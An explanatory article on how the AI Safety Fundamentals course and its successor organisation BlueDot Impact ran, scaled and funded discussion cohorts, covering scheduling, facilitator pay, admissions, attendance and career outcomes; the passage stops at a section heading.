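# AI Safety Fundamentals: how its discussion cohorts were run, enlarged and copied by universities

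## How a local reading group became a course for thousands

AI Safety Fundamentals is an introductory course on the dangers that advanced artificial intelligence may pose and the research and policy that might reduce them. It started online in 2021 and uses what its organisers call the cohort model. A cohort is a small group of participants, about five in 2021 and about eight now, who stay together throughout the course. Participants follow the same syllabus, which sets readings on one theme each week, and meet, usually by video call, to discuss them. A facilitator who knows the subject well enough to clear up confusion leads the discussion but does not lecture. The first rounds were run by EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In 2022 the organisers founded a nonprofit, BlueDot Impact,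 which runs the course's successors and says it has trained more than 10,000 people. Student groups at several universities run their own versions.

### The reading group and its faults

Before the course existed, the only regular activity for people interested in AI safety in Cambridge, England, was an open discussion group that Jamie Bernardi ran. Members read a technical paper or a blog post and met to talk about it. The group was also the only place to send newcomers, and it was unclear how much machine learning they needed to know. Beginners turned up, could not follow the discussion and did not come back. Experienced members kept having to explain the same basic concepts to whoever was new that week. Even the regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, because what they knew depended on which papers the group happened to pick.

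A beginner elsewhere had few better options. The usual advice in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. The posts were in no particular order, and an amateur could not easily tell an important one from a half-formed idea. Conversations with researchers took up the time of a small number of people and favoured beginners confident enough to ask an expert a basic question.

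Some researchers doubted that a course was needed, because they had taught themselves from the original papers and posts and suspected that anyone serious could do the same. The objection had some merit, since a person who works through such material alone has already shown some of what research demands, and course graduates had few places to continue learning. Bernardi replied mainly that capable people have other things to do, and that building one's own syllabus is slow and may miss the most important ideas. Another worry was that teaching people about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would inspire some of them to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers answered that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and later that ChatGPT had put AGI in the news anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT only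 in November 2022, so the second answer cannot justify the early rounds.

### From ten group leaders to 168 participants

In November 2020 Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge discussed the state of the reading group with Richard Ngo, then a Cambridge PhD student working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Ngo offered to put together a syllabus. Bernardi remembers them planning little more than an onboarding course for the group.

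The organisers first tried the syllabus on ten people who already led local AI safety groups in various countries. Ngo and another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, each took a cohort of five through seven weeks of it between January and March 2021. Group leaders suited the pilot because they could comment on the readings and then facilitate later rounds. A cohort course can only grow as fast as its supply of facilitators, and in 2021 few people knew the field well enough to lead a discussion of it. But the course was meant for newcomers, so a pilot with group leaders was a weak test of whether beginners could follow the material.

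EA Cambridge took the format from the effective altruism "fellowship", a seminar programme in which a small group works through set readings and meets to discuss them. Ngo added a syllabus that an expert had chosen for one technical field. Erwan favoured cohorts over self-paced study, arguing that people do the reading when others expect them to have done it, and that participants make friends who share the interest. The friendships probably matter more here than in most subjects, because someone worried about AI in 2021 would often have known nobody nearby who took the worry seriously.

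Applications for a public round opened in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50. EA Cambridge has published two totals, 268 and 258, and Bernardi later recalled 230. Lockdowns may partly explain the high number, since many people were stuck at home and looking for things to do online. EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, most of them outside the UK. After an introductory talk on machine learning for those who needed it, the cohorts met weekly for seven weeks from mid-July, and participants could then spend four weeks on a project of their own. Some applicants had asked for more on policy, so the organisers wrote a short governance syllabus that replaced the last three weeks for their cohorts.

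The next round, in early 2022, had separate tracks for technical alignment and for governance. For the alignment course, BlueDot Impact later reported 450 applications, 342 offers and a cost of roughly £440 per student. If "student" means everyone with an offer, the whole course cost about £150,000. Two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and one person then worked full-time for three months on logistics. The organisers also messaged acquaintances at the last minute to ask if they would facilitate, and BlueDot describes the shortage of facilitators as a significant barrier to growth.

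Accounts of these years number the rounds differently. The early 2022 round was the third if the pilot counts, but BlueDot's later analysis calls it the "second iteration", and the year-by-year history in BlueDot Impact's *About us* says the organisation launched its "first AI safety course" in 2022, with 400 participants. The 400 may include the governance track, which would explain the difference from 342.

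### BlueDot Impact and its names

BlueDot dates its founding to August 2022. Its founders had run the AGI safety course and a sister course on alternative proteins. When they announced BlueDot Impact, they said they wanted to focus solely on courses, whereas EA Cambridge was a local group with other work to do. Erwan, EA Cambridge's previous executive director, discussed the change that November in Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022).

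The course began as AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) and became AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF). For a time, BlueDot kept AISF as a separate brand with its own website, alongside Biosecurity Fundamentals. It has since merged the course name into its own, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists BlueDot as "formerly AI Safety Fundamentals". The name BlueDot also caused some trouble because another organisation in biosecurity already had it. The founders talked to the other BlueDot before going ahead, and at least one person who worked with both was annoyed. BlueDot Impact still states in a later description of itself that it is neither the Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases nor a note-taking app.

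Most of the changes that made larger numbers possible were administrative and came in 2023. At the start of that year the course was a static web page, and moving one participant to another cohort took staff five to ten minutes. By the end of the year, according to BlueDot Impact, software handled these moves and recorded attendance, and the same number of staff could launch a course every month instead of every four or five months. BlueDot also began hiring facilitators to lead many cohorts each. It estimated that more than 100 local groups were by then running their own courses with its syllabuses, without much encouragement. BlueDot's totals do not appear to include those groups' participants.

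### What the totals count

BlueDot Impact stated in its report on 2023 that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, and it listed a biosecurity pilot of 100 people separately. The history it now publishes gives 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026. The first two figures add up to 1,300, which does not obviously agree with the earlier total. The 400 refers to a single course, so other courses in 2022 could account for the difference, but they would have needed about 700 people between them.

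It is also unclear which of these numbers are for one year and which are running totals. The 10,000 must be a running total, since the same page gives it as the number trained to date. The 3,500 may well be one too. BlueDot still gave its total as "over 5,000" when it had raised $35 million, in 2025 at the earliest. If 3,500 people had trained in 2024 alone, the yearly figures would have added up to 4,800 by the end of that year, leaving very few for 2025, when BlueDot was launching courses monthly. As a running total, 3,500 would fit between 2,000 and 5,000.

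BlueDot's other published totals probably differ mostly because of their age. The employer profile in Impactpool's *BlueDot Impact* has over 7,000, and the current course page, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, has more than 10,000. Growth of that order seems real. What the number measures is less certain, for a few reasons:

- It covers several subjects. BlueDot Impact quotes the 10,000 across AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, so the number of people who have studied AI safety with BlueDot is smaller by an unknown amount.
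- It may mix enrolment with completion. BlueDot writes of people "trained", of "graduates" and of people who have "taken" a course. In its analysis of the 2022 alignment course it treated all 342 people with offers as participants, and it admits that it did not know at the time who was attending.
- It may count some people twice. BlueDot encourages participants to take one course and then a more specialised one, and it does not state whether the total is of people or of places.
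- The courses differ in length and content, so a participant from 2022 and one from 2026 did not take the same thing.

A safer statement is that more than 10,000 people have at least started a BlueDot course, if the organisation counts each person once.

### Who paid

Participants pay nothing. Most of the money in the early years came through Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants to the foundation Good Ventures. Good Ventures lists a first general support grant of $2,009,000, which its entry for the next grant dates to June 2022. BlueDot was founded two months later, so the money presumably went to the team while it was still setting up the organisation. Good Ventures also lists two smaller grants in 2023, one of £300,000 (about $389,000) in June (*BlueDot Impact*, 2023) and one of £1,220,321 (about $1.54 million) in July.

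Two figures are in circulation for the grant of August 2024. Open Philanthropy first announced £3,867,018, or nearly $5 million, over two years. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2024) now lists $2,468,511 over the same period and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. BlueDot's own history still says it raised $5 million in 2024, which matches the original announcement. The funder gives no reason for the reduction, but it is very unlikely to have lost confidence in the organisation, because BlueDot received a further grant of $25,649,888 over three years in 2025, by far the largest of the grants that Good Ventures lists.

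The five grants add up to about $32 million, counting the 2024 grant at its reduced size. In late 2025, BlueDot said it had raised $34 million since 2022, so a single grantmaker had provided more than nine tenths of its funding. The total has since doubled to $71 million. Dividing that by 10,000 would not give the cost of a place, because some of the money is for future years and BlueDot has also given away $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. The only published cost per student is the £440 from 2022, which predates both the automation and the hiring of facilitators to lead many cohorts each.

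In a post about a "startup studio", BlueDot Impact estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and argued that the number must reach 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. This appears to be the source of the claim that BlueDot aims to train 100,000 people, but the figure refers to the whole field's workforce, not to course places. BlueDot published a newer strategy post, "What we're building at BlueDot", on 12 September 2026. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* summarises that strategy as making sure the most important problems in AI safety and biosecurity have "capable owners", and the summary doesn't include a headcount.

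### The courses now

BlueDot Impact redesigned its courses in 2025 after interviewing more than 50 experts. OpenAI had announced its o3 reasoning model the previous December, and BlueDot had concluded that its courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. It now offers four cohort courses: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. Most people start with AGI Strategy, which is open to all backgrounds, and then specialise. The technical course assumes that participants know roughly how developers train a large language model. People who finish it can apply for a project sprint, in which they spend 30 hours on their own contribution with an expert mentor. The sprint serves much the same purpose as the optional project weeks of 2021. BlueDot also offers a free 90-minute introduction for complete newcomers.

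BlueDot no longer runs only online courses. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists full-time activities in San Francisco, including an eight-week fellowship that pays for flights, housing and food. The organisation moved its headquarters to the city in 2026, and its staff has grown from five in late 2025 to 20.

Each cohort course takes between 25 and 40 hours, and participants choose between a part-time and an intensive form with the same content. Technical AI Safety runs for six weeks at five hours a week or six days at five hours a day. In either form, a unit consists of two to three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour meeting. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* takes 25 hours, over five weeks or five days, which is almost exactly the time that participants spent on weekly reading and discussion in July and August 2021. The intensive form is more recent. At the end of 2023, every BlueDot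 course was part-time and lasted two to three months, because BlueDot reasoned that the most ambitious people already had demanding jobs.

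## How a cohort works, from timetable to facilitator

### Finding an hour that suits everyone

In 2021, EA Cambridge ranked the people it had admitted, using estimates of their knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage. The organisers then divided the ranking into groups of 15 and added three facilitators of a similar level to each group. Everyone marked their free hours on an online calendar. An algorithm written by Thomas Woodside searched each group's answers for three weekly cohort times, each suiting one facilitator and a different five participants.

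The published numbers fit this procedure. Five of the 28 facilitators led two cohorts, which makes 33 cohorts for 168 people, or just over five in each. Eleven groups of 15, each split into three cohorts of five, also make 33 cohorts. That leaves three people, who presumably each joined a cohort as its sixth member.

The ranking was meant to avoid the old reading group's mix of beginners and experts. Most facilitators thought afterwards that matching by expertise was important. About 83% of those who returned the feedback form felt comfortable contributing to discussions, but some of the others still felt less knowledgeable or more junior than the rest of their cohort.

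The calendar tool, LettuceMeet, handled time zones badly. It showed participants in India only one hour of each day, so Erwan collected their availability with another tool and copied it over by hand. Californians saw a column headed Sunday that began at 4 p.m., which was midnight in Britain, and included most of Monday. The calendar also showed the first week's dates, so some people entered their availability for that week only.

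By the following summer the team had its own system, which Bernardi, writing as Jamie B, described in *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer* (2022). A script clustered people with similar backgrounds, a web page collected their free hours, and a program split clusters of about 50 into cohorts of six with one facilitator. These tools did not yet work together well, and grouping still took 80 hours a week for the first two or three weeks of a round.

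Two years later, scheduling had become fairly routine. Adam Jones's *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024), BlueDot's own review of that round, reports that the scheduling tool worked without major changes. Applicants confirmed their place by entering their availability. Some offered only single hours, which were too short for a two-hour meeting, so BlueDot changed the form to require longer blocks. People with awkward hours are also more likely to find a suitable cohort when many cohorts meet each week.

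### The weekly meeting

Each week in 2021 was scheduled to include about two hours of reading and a 90-minute call, or about 25 hours over the seven weeks. People who returned the feedback form reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week, or about 34 hours in total. The programme also had a Slack workspace (a set of chat channels), five talks by researchers that drew about 30 people each, and two socials that drew about ten. An app paired people at random for one-to-one conversations, but its free version could match only 24 people at a time.

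The feedback form asked for ratings out of 10:

| Part of the course | Average rating, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Facilitator | 8.41 |
| Discussions | 7.80 |
| Speaker events | 7.76 |
| Readings | 7.48 |
| Project | 6.55 |
| Exercises | 5.74 |

Only 83 of the 168 participants filled in the form, and people who had stopped taking part were probably less likely to respond, so the average ratings may be too high. The ranking of the parts is more reliable than the ratings themselves, because mostly the same people rated every part.

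The exercises, longer questions to think about during or after the reading, failed because facilitators did not usually ask about them in the meeting. Participants therefore saw little point in doing them, though a minority found them very helpful. This fits Erwan's case for cohorts, since participants did do the reading, which the discussion depended on.

BlueDot later wrote meetings that depended on the exercises as well. In 2022 a facilitator still had only a few open-ended prompts to work from. By March 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* set out each meeting to the minute. The first full session, on what a world with very capable AI might look like, lasts an hour and 50 minutes:

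| Minutes | What the cohort does |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | Everyone writes questions about the reading in a shared document (5 minutes), reads the others' (2) and discusses them (8) |
| 15–45 | On how automated systems could fail: individual writing (5), conversation in pairs (9), group discussion (12), one written takeaway each (3) |
| 45–50 | Break |
| 50–95 | Role-play: individual ideas (8), a group plan (12), individual ideas after a piece of news (5), a group response (12) |
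| 95–110 | Written takeaways and feedback (5), closing discussion (5) |

In the role-play, a fictional company will release an AI tomorrow that can do many remote jobs, and only the cohort knows. The facilitator presses people to make their ideas concrete and argue over them, then reveals a hidden passage in the document, in which the release has gone ahead, North Korea has stolen the model, and world leaders want the cohort's advice. The facilitator can run this without lecturing. They keep time, open and close the breakout rooms (separate video calls for pairs), and ask one or two people to summarise what their pair discussed.

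On this plan, people spend 33 minutes writing or reading in silence, 49 talking as a group and 9 talking in pairs. Pairs matter more in larger cohorts because each person has less time to speak to the whole group. If everyone speaks equally, five participants and a facilitator get 15 minutes each in a 90-minute conversation, while eight participants and a facilitator get about 13 minutes each even in two hours. Silent writing probably also helps people who are slow to interrupt or whose English is weaker, since their views are in the document before anyone speaks.

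BlueDot builds the second session around an exercise for which each participant has researched a case of an AI system doing something its designers did not intend. In pairs, participants explain their cases to each other from memory, so anyone who skipped the exercise has no case to explain. The listeners then tell the whole cohort what they have learnt. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that participants on the whole liked the readings, exercises and activities very much. Their main complaint was about the course website, which sometimes lost their written answers.

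The cohort first held an 80-minute icebreaker with four rounds of six-minute one-to-one conversations. Members also agreed on their own rules for discussion, including how to signal that they wanted to speak and what preparation to expect.

Current practice leaves less of this to the group. In "How I facilitate", an August 2026 post on the BlueDot Impact blog, Chris Strahle describes introducing a set of default rules at the first meeting and offering to adjust any that do not work. Cameras stay on, microphones usually stay unmuted, and people raise a virtual hand to speak. When someone has talked for a minute or two, Strahle raises a hand as a sign to finish within two sentences or 30 seconds. If that fails, Strahle summarises the point and passes to the next person. Before the meeting, Strahle writes out answers to the exercises, reminds everyone to prepare two days ahead, and asks who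 is preparing which topic so that they don't all choose the same one.

Strahle used to let unprepared participants listen in silence, but they still disrupted the session and often turned up unprepared again. Strahle now asks them to move to another session, which only works if there is one. This is the experience of one facilitator, whose sample messages are written to a biosecurity group, and other facilitators may be more lenient.

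### Finding, training and paying facilitators

By the organisers' rough classification, few of the 28 facilitators in 2021 were machine learning experts: 11 had the machine learning background of a computer science undergraduate, 13 had machine learning skills but no doctorate, three had a doctorate in the field and one was a professional. The 15 who answered a survey had read, on average, about two thirds of the core readings before the course began. EA Cambridge offered facilitators a one-hour training workshop, in which they practised handling a difficult discussion.

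They very likely worked for free, though nobody seems to have said so outright. The organisers reported no payments for that summer and presented pay as a feature of the next round. They said they wanted people to be able to contribute whatever their financial situation, which would have been an odd thing to add if pay were already normal. Richard Ngo's announcement of the 2022 course also didn't mention pay at first, and he added it in December 2021.

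Jamie B's *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme* (2021) offered £800 for about four hours a week over eight weeks, or £25 an hour. Facilitators could decline the money or donate it. Applicants had to know at least half of the readings or concepts but did not need experience leading discussions. Former participants were obvious recruits. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds describes joining as a participant in 2021 and being offered paid facilitating work in both 2022 and 2023. Facilitators remained in short supply despite the stipend.

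BlueDot's next solution was to have each facilitator lead more cohorts. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Teaching Fellow*, a 2024 advert, describes a 16-week job of 15 to 30 hours a week, leading five to ten cohorts. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment* explains that applicants for the alignment version led a practice session with the interviewers playing the participants. This tests facilitation skill more directly than an ordinary interview would.

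BlueDot says that people who lead several cohorts teach better, help participants more after the course and give more detailed feedback on the syllabus. This is plausible, since they repeat the same session many times in a few weeks. It could also be a selection effect, because good facilitators are more likely to want several cohorts and BlueDot is more likely to give them several.

Pay has risen, although the advertised hourly rates need some care:

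| Role | Pay | Expected hours | Pay per hour on those hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator, early 2022 | £800 a round | 4 a week for 8 weeks | £25 |
| Facilitator, before the current rates | £80 per discussion unit | 5 per unit | £16 |
| Teaching fellow, 2024 | £4,900–£9,600 a round | 15–30 a week for 16 weeks | About £20 |
| Facilitator, 2026 | $250 per session for the first group | 5 per session | $50 |

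Instead of £16, BlueDot advertised £27 to £40 an hour on the course's former website, AI Safety Fundamentals, based on what earlier facilitators had reported. That range implies two to three hours' work per unit, but the same page told applicants to expect five. The higher rate may be right for someone who knows the material or leads several groups, but a newcomer with one cohort would have earned much less per hour. The teaching fellows' pay matches the same rates multiplied by five to ten cohorts, so the new role brought more work without a higher rate of pay.

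BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator* lists higher rates. Facilitators now earn $1,250 for one cohort of the five-session AGI Strategy course and $150 a session for each further cohort, since they have already done the preparation. The requirements have also risen. BlueDot wants facilitators with knowledge well beyond the syllabus, direct experience in the field and the ability to spot talented participants, and it rules out people who prefer to lecture. It pays a further $250 for mentoring talented participants individually.

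Facilitator training also grew, from the one-hour workshop to two weeks of preparation before each round. Each week included two hours of independent study and a two-hour discussion. The training focused on how to facilitate, on the assumption that applicants already knew about AI safety.

For the five-day courses, BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Safety* asks for facilitators to lead daily discussions of one to two hours. It notes that there is demand at almost any time of day or night.

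### When people move

A fixed weekly meeting is hard to keep for two months. In 2021, finding another cohort for people who had missed their session was one of the main administrative jobs. By 2024, participants could switch cohorts through the course website, either for a week or permanently. Jones counted 1,052 requests to switch in the March 2024 round.

Software handled 85% of these requests and staff handled the other 15%, or about 158. BlueDot Impact reported that each move took five to ten minutes in early 2023. At that rate, handling every request by hand would have taken 88 to 175 hours. The 158 left to staff would have taken 13 to 26 hours, but probably took longer because people usually asked staff for help when none of the available sessions suited them. The only options left were then an oversized cohort or one at the wrong level.

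Some of this work was avoidable. At one point automatic switching broke, so all the requests went to staff. On other days the page loaded so slowly that people could not see the available sessions. Manual requests fell after BlueDot began requiring a reason for each one, although some participants may have skipped their session instead of asking to switch.

So much switching must make it harder for cohort members to become friends. But without switching, someone with a scheduling clash misses the discussion, or the whole cohort has to look for a new time. Jones thought BlueDot had the balance about right.

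A few of the 2021 cohorts dwindled to nothing, while others thrived. In 2024, staff checked past and expected attendance, broke up cohorts that had become too small and moved their members to others. They generally capped cohorts at eight or nine people, but raised the cap when many people needed a new place. Breaking up a cohort is unpleasant for its members, but so is a discussion with only two participants, and a large round has other cohorts they can join.

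BlueDot also tried using software to remove participants who missed two sessions in a row. A bug caused it to remove some people who should have stayed, and it sent confusing emails that staff then had to answer. Jones found no clear fall in absences, which might be because of the bug. Few people complained about being correctly removed, so the rule itself may be sound.

The core team received about 300 email requests and 250 on Slack during the round, most commonly about switching cohorts.

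### The project phase

The optional project in 2021 was meant to take about ten hours. The organisers gave full details only around week six, and a talk on how research leads to practical results came near the end of the project weeks, too late for most people to use. Many participants wanted more time, more feedback or someone to work with. The average rating was 6.55, partly because people who never completed a project gave most of the low scores.

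A course had already included projects in 2021, although a later post by BlueDot Impact describes March 2023 as the first time. BlueDot either overlooked the earlier projects or counted only the project phases it organised under its own name. The 2023 projects leaned towards career planning, and BlueDot then decided that participants should do actual research, because skills learnt on one kind of task transfer poorly to another.

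In the March 2024 round, BlueDot regrouped participants before the project phase so that people with similar projects could help each other. Jones calls this a mistake. It confused participants and facilitators, it required new scheduling, and some people said they would rather have stayed with their cohort of eight weeks. From June 2024 cohorts stayed together, which also let participants see a wider range of projects. According to BlueDot Impact, a larger share of participants then completed a project, but they also had examples from the previous round to follow, so keeping cohorts together may not be the reason.

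Small grants were a more successful experiment. Participants could claim back costs such as computing time, and BlueDot approved 93% of applications, taking about seven hours on average to decide. The median award was £200, and Jones expected the scheme to cost about £2,250 in total, including staff time. Two of the prize-winning projects had received a grant, and most applicants said they would have done a much smaller project or none without the money.

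Now that people apply separately for the project sprint, they presumably join a new group for it. BlueDot Impact's *Mentor* describes four weekly sessions, each with a one-hour group check-in and about four hours of individual support, for which the mentor receives $250. The mentor's task is to make sure everyone publishes something.

### What a round costs in staff time

In 2022, the logistics of a course were a full-time job for three months. In 2024, BlueDot estimated that they took about a fifth of one person's time, which is less than one month of full-time work over a round of roughly four months.

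The saving is smaller than the estimate suggests, because the estimate covers only logistics. In March 2024, writing the syllabus took the most staff time. Staff also spent several days reading applications, and somebody had to build and repair the software. BlueDot Impact advertised a full-time contract from January to May 2025 for an *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist*, at £30 to £40 an hour. The contractor would run several programmes at once, dealing with facilitators, participants' questions, project submissions and certificates.

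## Who was admitted, who stayed and what they did afterwards

### Choosing the participants

In 2021 the application form asked open-ended questions, such as what people wanted to learn about AI safety. Some applicants wrote a lot and others a single sentence. The organisers found the answers hard to compare and thought they had probably turned away good people who wrote briefly. Even so, nearly two thirds of applicants got in that year, and about three quarters did in early 2022.

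Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, describes a more structured process. Most decisions were based on applicants' answers to three open questions. Reviewers scored each application on several criteria, usually from 1 to 5, then used the scores and their own judgement to grade it "strong no", "weak no", "neutral", "weak yes" or "strong yes". After a second look, BlueDot usually accepted the "weak yes" and "strong yes" applicants and some of the neutral ones. A shortage of facilitators limited the number of places.

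By then, BlueDot had started using AI to score applications. In a pilot, AI systems scored them as accurately as people did, once staff had defined the criteria clearly and adjusted the prompt. A person still read and decided on every application, which took several days when there were more than a thousand. Staff rarely used the total score and preferred rules that combined particular scores. BlueDot published the code, and applicants can ask for a person to redo their scores. It also tries to flag unusual applicants for a closer look, but Jones admitted that nobody had rigorously tested whether these safeguards prevent bias. The pilot can't settle that, because an AI system that agrees with human scorers may also share their biases.

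People were still reading applications in early 2025, when BlueDot Impact advertised for reviewers who knew the field. The advert, *AI Safety Course Application Reviewer*, offered £30 an hour and allowed two to three minutes for each application.

Applicants had to make their plans clear quickly. According to BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications*, 54% of the people it rejected in June 2024 had been too vague about how they would use the course to contribute to AI safety. BlueDot wanted to know what applicants would do next, how the course would help and why that would make AI safer. Applicants could be undecided if they explained what they were considering.

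Another 35% of rejected applicants had misread the course's focus, which was technical research on catastrophic risks. In one of BlueDot's invented examples, an engineer who wants to make a clothing shop's recommendations reliable and unbiased has chosen the wrong course. In another, a data scientist researching new ways to remove bias from credit models would probably get in with strong technical skills, but applicants working on catastrophic risks would take priority. Most of the rest lacked relevant skills or achievements, or had not explained them clearly.

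After staff had made their decisions, a language model sorted the rejected applications into these categories, and staff checked random samples. The categories were not the admission criteria. The percentages show which faults were common among rejected applicants, but some successful applicants may have had the same faults.

BlueDot has since become more selective. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* reports that it rejects more than half of applicants. It looks for people who are already applying for jobs, building things, writing or talking to people in the field, and it has rejected people from prestigious institutions who sent in three-word applications. Selecting this way is sensible for a course built on discussion, but someone who is already applying for jobs in AI safety may well get one without the course. As BlueDot gets better at finding such people, its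 career figures will improve even if the course adds nothing.

### What the grades predicted

After the March 2024 round, Jones compared participants with a "strong yes" with everyone else on the course:

| Outcome | "Strong yes" participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator named them as especially promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

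Only the difference in facilitators' recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Jones made three comparisons. If the grades had no predictive value, three independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold about 14% of the time. The difference may also reflect traits that both application reviewers and facilitators liked, such as confidence and fluent English.

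Jones suspects that two tendencies cancelled each other out. People with the best applications were often keener to learn, but they were also busier, and some already did similar work in senior jobs and saw no need for a project. Interviews with participants support this, though it can't be confirmed from the numbers.

A more serious limitation is that Jones could only compare people who got in, so nobody knows how applicants graded "weak no" or "strong no" would have done. The grades might separate suitable from unsuitable applicants quite well even if they are poor at ranking the suitable ones.

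Jones also found that 20% of "strong participants" had a neutral grade, compared with 25% of everyone on the course, and took this as a sign that the grades had some predictive power. But anyone with a "strong yes" automatically counted as a strong participant, so neutral applicants would have been underrepresented even if the grades predicted nothing.

Jones looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them. They had strong skills and were now seriously trying to get into AI safety, or already working in it. This is evidence that selection missed good people and that good people can enter the field without a place on the course, although a handful of cases can't show how often.

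### Who kept coming

Attendance differed by career stage more clearly than by grade:

| Career stage, March 2024 | Sessions attended | Excluding people who never came | Absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.6 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| High school students | 4.5 | Not published | 3.4 |

About half of the gap between professionals and undergraduates came from people who never turned up. The absences also include sessions that participants made up with another cohort, so they partly reflect timetable changes. Undergraduates made a disproportionate number of the switching requests that staff had to handle by hand.

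PhD students did best on projects, with 27% submitting a high-quality one. Postdocs and professors did worst, at 6%, but Jones does not give the size of either group, and 6% may be only one or two people. BlueDot decided to start favouring PhD students, keep favouring professionals and give undergraduates lower priority. It had already set a very high bar for high school students and planned to ask them for more evidence of commitment.

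Jones suggests that professionals have more regular hours, and that those who choose an online course may be unusually serious. Favouring them should make cohorts more stable, but it is less clear whether it produces more AI safety work. Undergraduates attend fewer sessions, but their plans may be less fixed, so the course could be more likely to change them.

BlueDot decided against selecting by country. Of the strong participants whose country it knew, 94% came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of other participants. Better education, more free time or a faster internet connection could explain the difference, and rejecting applicants because of their country would be unfair to those who had all three.

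How many people finish depends on the definition. In 2021, about 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions. In the March 2024 round, participants earned a certificate by attending almost all the sessions, or by attending most of them and submitting a project of at least moderate quality. BlueDot Impact later published these figures:

| | March 2024 | June 2024 |
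|---|---|---|
| Participants who attended session 8 | 71% | 67% |
| Participants who submitted a project | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted projects rated high-quality | 42% | 56% |
| Participants with a high-quality project | 15% | 28% |

BlueDot thinks attendance fell because the June course was a week longer. For the projects, it introduced templates, weekly goals and more explicit feedback between participants, which probably helped. It also hired judges through an open advert for the first time, having relied before on staff, facilitators and other contacts. Some of the apparent improvement in project quality could come from the change of judges.

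The 15% for March is higher than both figures in Jones's earlier comparison, in which 14% of "strong yes" participants and 12% of the rest had a high-quality project. The overall figure should lie between those two. Late projects probably explain the difference, because Jones was writing in early July, when some participants had yet to submit.

Bernardi has said that close to 80% of participants complete AI Safety Fundamentals, compared with about 20% for large open online courses, but later explained that the 80% was from memory and meant people who attended all eight discussions. In March 2024, fewer than a third of participants missed no more than one session, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% figure even allowing for those who made up a session elsewhere. The comparison also favours BlueDot because it selects its participants, while most open courses let anyone enrol. BlueDot Impact's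 *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses* advises people not to apply unless they have at least five hours a week to spare.

### Careers after the course

The counterfactual effect of a course is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so any estimate needs either a comparison with similar people who did not take the course or a judgement about what the participants would have done.

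The 83 participants who returned EA Cambridge's 2021 feedback form put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% on average, and recalled that it had been 57.5% before the course. EA Cambridge asked for both figures afterwards because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their interest. That's a reasonable concern, but people who have just finished a seven-week course may also want to believe that it changed them. If the 85 participants who didn't respond had not changed their minds, the average rise would be about 5 percentage points instead of 10.5.

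These were also only intentions. The 15 facilitators who answered the facilitator survey were more cautious, estimating on average that 1.5 of their participants were at least 80% likely to pursue such a career. A lower likelihood is not always a bad result. One participant had been considering AI safety for five years and used the course to decide against it.

BlueDot Impact judged from applications that 18 of the 342 people offered places on the 2022 alignment course were already working on AI safety. Two years later, it looked everyone up online, sent out a survey and counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time. That is 36% of the 342, although BlueDot published 37%.

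Of the 105 additional people, 20 had other career plans, or none, when they applied. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion credits the course with all 20. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot says the course helped them find suitable jobs sooner and do them better.

The course cost about £150,000 in total, and the cost per person depends on whom one credits to it:

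| People credited to the course | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the field | 105 | £1,430 |
| Everyone who had other plans or none | 20 | £7,500 |
| The smallest majority of those 20 | 11 | £13,700 |

The £1,430 figure is correct only if none of the 105 would have entered the field otherwise, which even BlueDot does not claim. The £7,500 figure is based on giving the course full credit for the 20 and none for the 85, which is too harsh if the course sped people up. BlueDot doesn't estimate how much time people saved, but if the course brought each of the 85 into the field three months earlier, for example, that would be about 21 extra years of work at roughly £7,100 a year, before counting anyone whose plans changed.

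The count of 123 also has problems. BlueDot used application forms for the first count and added online searches and a survey for the second, so it may have missed some people's earlier safety work. It may also have missed people whose current jobs leave little trace online. It gives no response rate for the survey. Without attendance records, it could not check whether people who finished the course were more likely to enter the field than people who never came.

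The field also changed between the two counts, most obviously with the release of ChatGPT. Some of the 85 would surely have found jobs anyway, and perhaps some of the 20 would have too. Anyone who applies for a course on AI alignment has shown an interest in it, whatever career plans they describe. Many applicants also had contacts who could have pointed them elsewhere. In the March 2024 round, 60% of the people Jones counted as accepted had come through a recommendation.

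### The missing comparison group

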